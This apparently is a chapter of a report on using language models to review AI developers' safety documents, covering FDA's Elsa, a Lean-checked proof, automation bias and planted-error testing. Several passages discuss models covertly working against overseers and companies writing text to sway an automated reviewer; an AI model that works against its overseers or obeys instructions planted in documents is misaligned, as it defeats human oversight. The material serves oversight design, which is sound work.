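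This plan benefits from hindsight, since METR and the press have already shown which passages mattered. A reviewer in August might have spent eight hours on something harmless. Even choosing the right passages would not have settled whether the models were safe, because METR needed around 1,000 hours and the company's own data to assess just automated research.

But asking for a central estimate would have taken a minute, and the answer would have shown how close Anthropic was to its threshold. The AI Office could have demanded that number and fined Anthropic for refusing, whereas a blogger could only have asked and hoped for a reply.

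## Review by machine

A language model can read Anthropic's August report in minutes, while a person needs about nine hours. It can also read every other developer's documents on the same day, and each new version as it arrives. If its answers were reliable, the AI Office's safety unit would no longer have to choose which documents to read. But their reliability depends on the task, because spotting a missing chapter is much easier than judging an experiment.

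### What a language model can take on

Checking that a document has all its required parts is the easiest task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it well on privacy policies, and checking a safety document at intake should be no harder.

Models also seem good at extracting claims. GPT-5.1 made few mistakes in the statements it took from privacy policies, though it may have missed other statements. The three researchers who worked through GPT-5's system card could have started from a model's list of claims and spent more of their time looking for what was missing.

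Ordinary software can compare the exact wording of two versions of a document without error. A language model helps when a company has moved or rephrased a passage, or when the reviewer wants to compare different kinds of document. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an FDA reviewer who used the agency's assistant to compare test reports with published technical standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found "only two minor mistakes". This is one person's experience, and nobody reported how many answers there were.

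Finding contradictions is harder. Models flagged 120 contradictions in privacy policies, but only 18 were real. If a person needed 20 minutes to check each flag, finding those 18 would take 40 hours. That time could still be worthwhile for a risk report. METR found an important discrepancy in Anthropic's staff survey by comparing two public documents, and a machine could make thousands of such comparisons.

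A model can also propose defeaters for a safety case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues tested this on the safety arguments for two systems in *CoDefeater* (2024). The models found some defeaters that experts already knew about and some plausible new ones. This early work showed that models could help with brainstorming, but it did not establish how many serious problems they would miss.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested models on a related task, finding errors in published papers. They gave models 83 papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough to require a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, but found only 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported were known errors. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same error twice. People had found all 91, though only after publication. Models have improved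 a great deal since o3, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models would find. The test design is still useful because it counts both missed errors and false alarms.

Models have made more obvious progress at re-running analyses. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI agent the code and data behind a published paper. At the hardest level, the agent must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. The best agent in 2024 succeeded on 21 percent of these tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 95 percent, after the researchers corrected some grading errors. An overseer with a developer's code and data could have a machine repeat many of the developer's analyses. This would show whether the code produces the reported numbers, but not whether the tests behind them are sound.

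### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for all its staff, on June 2, 2025. The FDA said staff could use it to summarise side effects, compare drug labels, write code for databases and choose which sites to inspect. The commissioner, Marty Makary, quoted a reviewer who said that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes.

Some staff were less impressed. Two senior officials told Al-Faruque that Elsa gave the wrong name for the current commissioner because its knowledge ended in April 2024. In July 2025, CNN interviewed six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies. One warned, "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable." Futurism reported that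 another complained about the time lost to being extra vigilant.

Makary acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, but said that other language models could too. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, also acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. An FDA spokesman accused CNN of relying on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. He did not answer when Gizmodo asked him what CNN had got wrong.

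Six people are a tiny sample of the FDA's staff, and neither side gave an error rate. But the good and bad accounts may both be right. The satisfied reviewer had uploaded the documents and asked questions about them. Several complaints were about questions Elsa answered without the relevant files, such as how many drugs of a certain type the agency had approved for children.

The FDA has since given Elsa better access to its files. On May 6, 2026, it launched Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. The FDA said it had begun connecting the two so that staff would not have to upload documents for each conversation. Elsa can now also analyse numerical data and draw charts. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the agency had replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude,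 with Google's Gemini by the time of the launch.

At a conference that week, officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, and that AI had cut this sharply. But Steven Musser, a senior food scientist at the agency, warned that the tools do not weigh the quality of evidence. An assistant might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing which studies were sound. Turow (2026) adds in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that answers can change from one query to the next. A reviewer can ask a current model to criticise each study's design, but someone still has to decide whether the criticism is right.

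Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, all of whom had promoted Elsa, had left the FDA by July, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* In the same article, a former FDA official said it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. The agency also appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI in 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

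FDA staff were still using AI tools in November, according to an agency web page (FDA, 2026). The page calls the technology "super intelligence" because a presidential order now requires that term. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs that month (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A short-staffed agency has more reason to use Elsa but fewer people to check its answers.

### A proof of 43 million lines

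Machines are far better at checking formal proofs. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These are the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

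Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. At 50 lines to a page and three minutes a page, reading the code would take about 43,000 hours, or nearly 29 years for one person working 1,500 hours a year.

Nobody has to read the whole proof, because the agents wrote it in Lean, a language for exact mathematical statements. A fairly small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results under fixed rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the step. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend, but these are a tiny part of the whole.

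The work also exposed a mistake in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true even though that proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it in a different way.

Even when a proof "is checked in Lean", readers should ask what exactly the code proves, because an AI could define a term slightly wrongly and then correctly prove a statement that nobody wanted. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Three papers without any code have since been retracted over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the Lean language. The post recommends extra tests for code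 written by AI and reports that nobody has yet run them systematically on many of these papers.

### What a safety claim lacks

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had two premises that together implied its conclusion. Someone could write that argument in Lean in a few lines, and Lean's proof checker would accept it immediately. The outside reviewers didn't dispute the logic, but they doubted that a model would need to be as stealthy as a top human to cause severe harm, which logic alone can't settle.

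A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, but the important claims in a safety document depend on experiments, staff judgement and often data that the company has not disclosed. Vague words are another obstacle, since a program cannot determine whether a model could cause "severe harm" until someone defines the term.

| Claim | What a machine can check in the documents | What a reviewer needs from elsewhere |
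|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm | Whether the premises imply the conclusion | Evidence that the premises are true |
| No surveyed employee thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher | Whether the system card gives the same answers | Why five people changed their answers |
| AI has not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | Whether the threshold has changed since the last report | The company's own estimate and the data behind it |
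| Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Which other claims depend on this one | Monitoring records and trials with planted bad behaviour |

Machines could also help with the last column if the overseer had the data. An AI agent could search the records of Anthropic's contractor chats for signs of weapons research far faster than a team of people could. But having such an agent would not give the overseer the legal power to demand the records.

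A developer could also make part of a safety argument more formal by publishing its claims in a structured file that links each claim to its evidence and to the claims that depend on it. Software could then reliably find missing links and circular arguments. This would save reviewers much of the work of reconstructing the argument, but they would still have to judge whether each piece of evidence was good.

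### Reviewers who trust the tool too much

A reviewer who receives a confident summary may stop looking for problems. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

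Someone with weeks to review a safety case might do better than radiologists, who grade scans quickly. But an AI's mistake about a long document could be harder to notice, because checking may mean reading the document. Athni worries that reviewers who rarely work with the original evidence will gradually lose the skill to evaluate it. Errors could also spread further now that one assistant searches many of the FDA's systems.

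The tool should be compared with what the office would do without it. The examiners overseeing JPMorgan had emails explaining that a new model was about to cut the bank's reported risk, but they did not follow up. Even a tool that made frequent mistakes might have flagged a risk figure that suddenly halved, and an examiner could have checked it with one phone call. Trusting the tool too much is more dangerous when it reports that nothing is wrong, because the reviewer then has no specific claim to check.

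### Writing for machine readers

Companies have already changed how they write because machines read their documents. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang studied this in SEC filings. They used server records from the SEC's EDGAR database to count downloads by computers that fetched filings in batches, and they scored how easily a program could process each filing.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* that filings with higher expected machine downloads were easier for machines to process. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, which is like moving from the middle of the ranking to about the 59th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve. Other downloads had no meaningful link with readability. This part of the study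 shows only a correlation, and making a document easier to process is usually helpful anyway.

Their evidence on wording is more worrying. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial documents, and many trading programs adopted it. Companies with many machine downloads then began to avoid those words. They did not avoid words from an older Harvard dictionary that researchers had long used to measure tone. This difference is hard to explain unless companies were writing for the programs. In the journal version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added a second event, the 2018 release of a language model called BERT, and also attributed a decline in measured negative wording to machine readers.

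Current language models take account of meaning, so avoiding a list of words is a crude way to influence them. But a company can also test its text on the same kind of model that the regulator uses. FDA officials have told companies to expect AI to examine their submissions, and Turow, a lawyer, advises running a submission through AI before filing it. A company can use this check to find and do a missing analysis, or to reword a weak section until the model stops flagging it, and the overseer sees no flagged problems in either case.

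A company can also write text to sway an automated reader. An overseer should therefore treat a company's document as evidence, never as instructions for the reviewing model, and should not rely on the model to notice every attempt. Companies would find it harder to prepare if the overseer kept some of the review questions secret, as the SEC does with some of its criteria for choosing which filings to review.

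Machine writing may also make documents longer. Elsa can now generate documents, and a developer can use AI to turn one page of results into ten pages of explanation with almost no effort. If the overseer then uses AI to shorten it back to one page, both sides have gained little and each step may have introduced errors. The length of Axiom's proof did no harm because the kernel checked every line, but every extra page of a safety document gives a person more to verify. An office could therefore reasonably require developers to submit their claims, evidence and data separately from the explanation.

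### A model built by the company under review

The FDA could use Claude or Gemini without an obvious conflict of interest, since neither Anthropic nor Google was the applicant for most of the drugs. An AI office would have a harder choice, because the best models for reviewing Anthropic's risk report come from Anthropic and its competitors. When METR reviewed Anthropic, it used free access to the company's models.

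Claude may be biased towards Anthropic, its developer. Its training could easily have given it a favourable view of Anthropic's methods, even if Anthropic did not intend this. The review may also be circular. If the report argues that Claude does not secretly work against its overseers, a reviewer who asks Claude to check the evidence is already assuming part of the answer. The risk is smaller when a person can verify the result, as when a statistician inspects the code Claude wrote to recalculate an average.

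A competitor's model avoids the circularity, but its maker might gain from a harsh review, and sending it a confidential report could reveal trade secrets. The FDA has similar concerns about HALO, because its staff may not use one company's application in reviewing another's. The agency keeps Elsa in a secure environment and says the model does not train on companies' submissions. An AI office could do the same, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The second option would keep the documents private and prevent the developer from changing the reviewing model without notice, though such a model might be less capable.

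### Testing the automated reviewer

An office can estimate how many errors its tool misses by planting some. Suppose staff add 20 mistakes to a copy of a risk report, such as a changed number or a citation that does not support its claim. The tool finds 16 of them, which suggests a detection rate of 80 percent. If it also finds 12 genuine errors, the report probably contains about 15 (12 ÷ 0.8), so the tool has missed about three.

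With only 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Changed numbers are easy to plant and probably easy to find, but a missing threat or a badly designed experiment is harder to imitate. Staff should therefore take some of the test errors from past reviews. For example, an office could use the weak first premise in DeepMind's safety case, as long as the model had not already seen the published criticism.

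The FDA has an automated test, REN Bench, that compares language models' answers with the agency's own data. Turow gives no results from it but reports that AI-assisted redaction of confidential information reached 98 percent accuracy. That could still leave 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Revealing a trade secret is much worse than hiding a harmless sentence, so an office needs separate error rates for the two.

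Using several models can reduce the number of missed errors. If two models each miss 30 percent of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 9 percent of errors will escape both. If they always miss the same errors, the second model adds nothing. Models' mistakes usually overlap in part, because companies train them on much of the same text. In the privacy-policy test, any single run would have missed most of the real contradictions, so additional runs are probably worth paying for, though each also produces false alarms that someone has to check.

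Links to source passages would have addressed the worst complaints about Elsa. If the tool must link every statement to a page, a reviewer can spot an invented study in a minute. The FDA says its current system can trace answers to the underlying data. Links help much less with omissions, because a reviewer has no passage to open when a summary leaves out a warning.

The last safeguard is a person who takes responsibility for the result. The FDA says its experts verify everything that goes into Elsa, Elsa's analysis and how staff use the output. If they checked all of this fully, Elsa would save little time, so reviewers presumably check some answers more carefully than others. A signature alone is weak protection. For example, QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without having read any of BAE's reports.

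An office can make sign-off more meaningful by asking reviewers to write down their own doubts about the key claims before they see the machine's list, as DeepMind's outside reviewers did before they saw each other's notes. It can also plant a few errors in the machine's output and record how often reviewers catch them. If they keep approving the planted errors, the office needs to give them more time or fewer documents.
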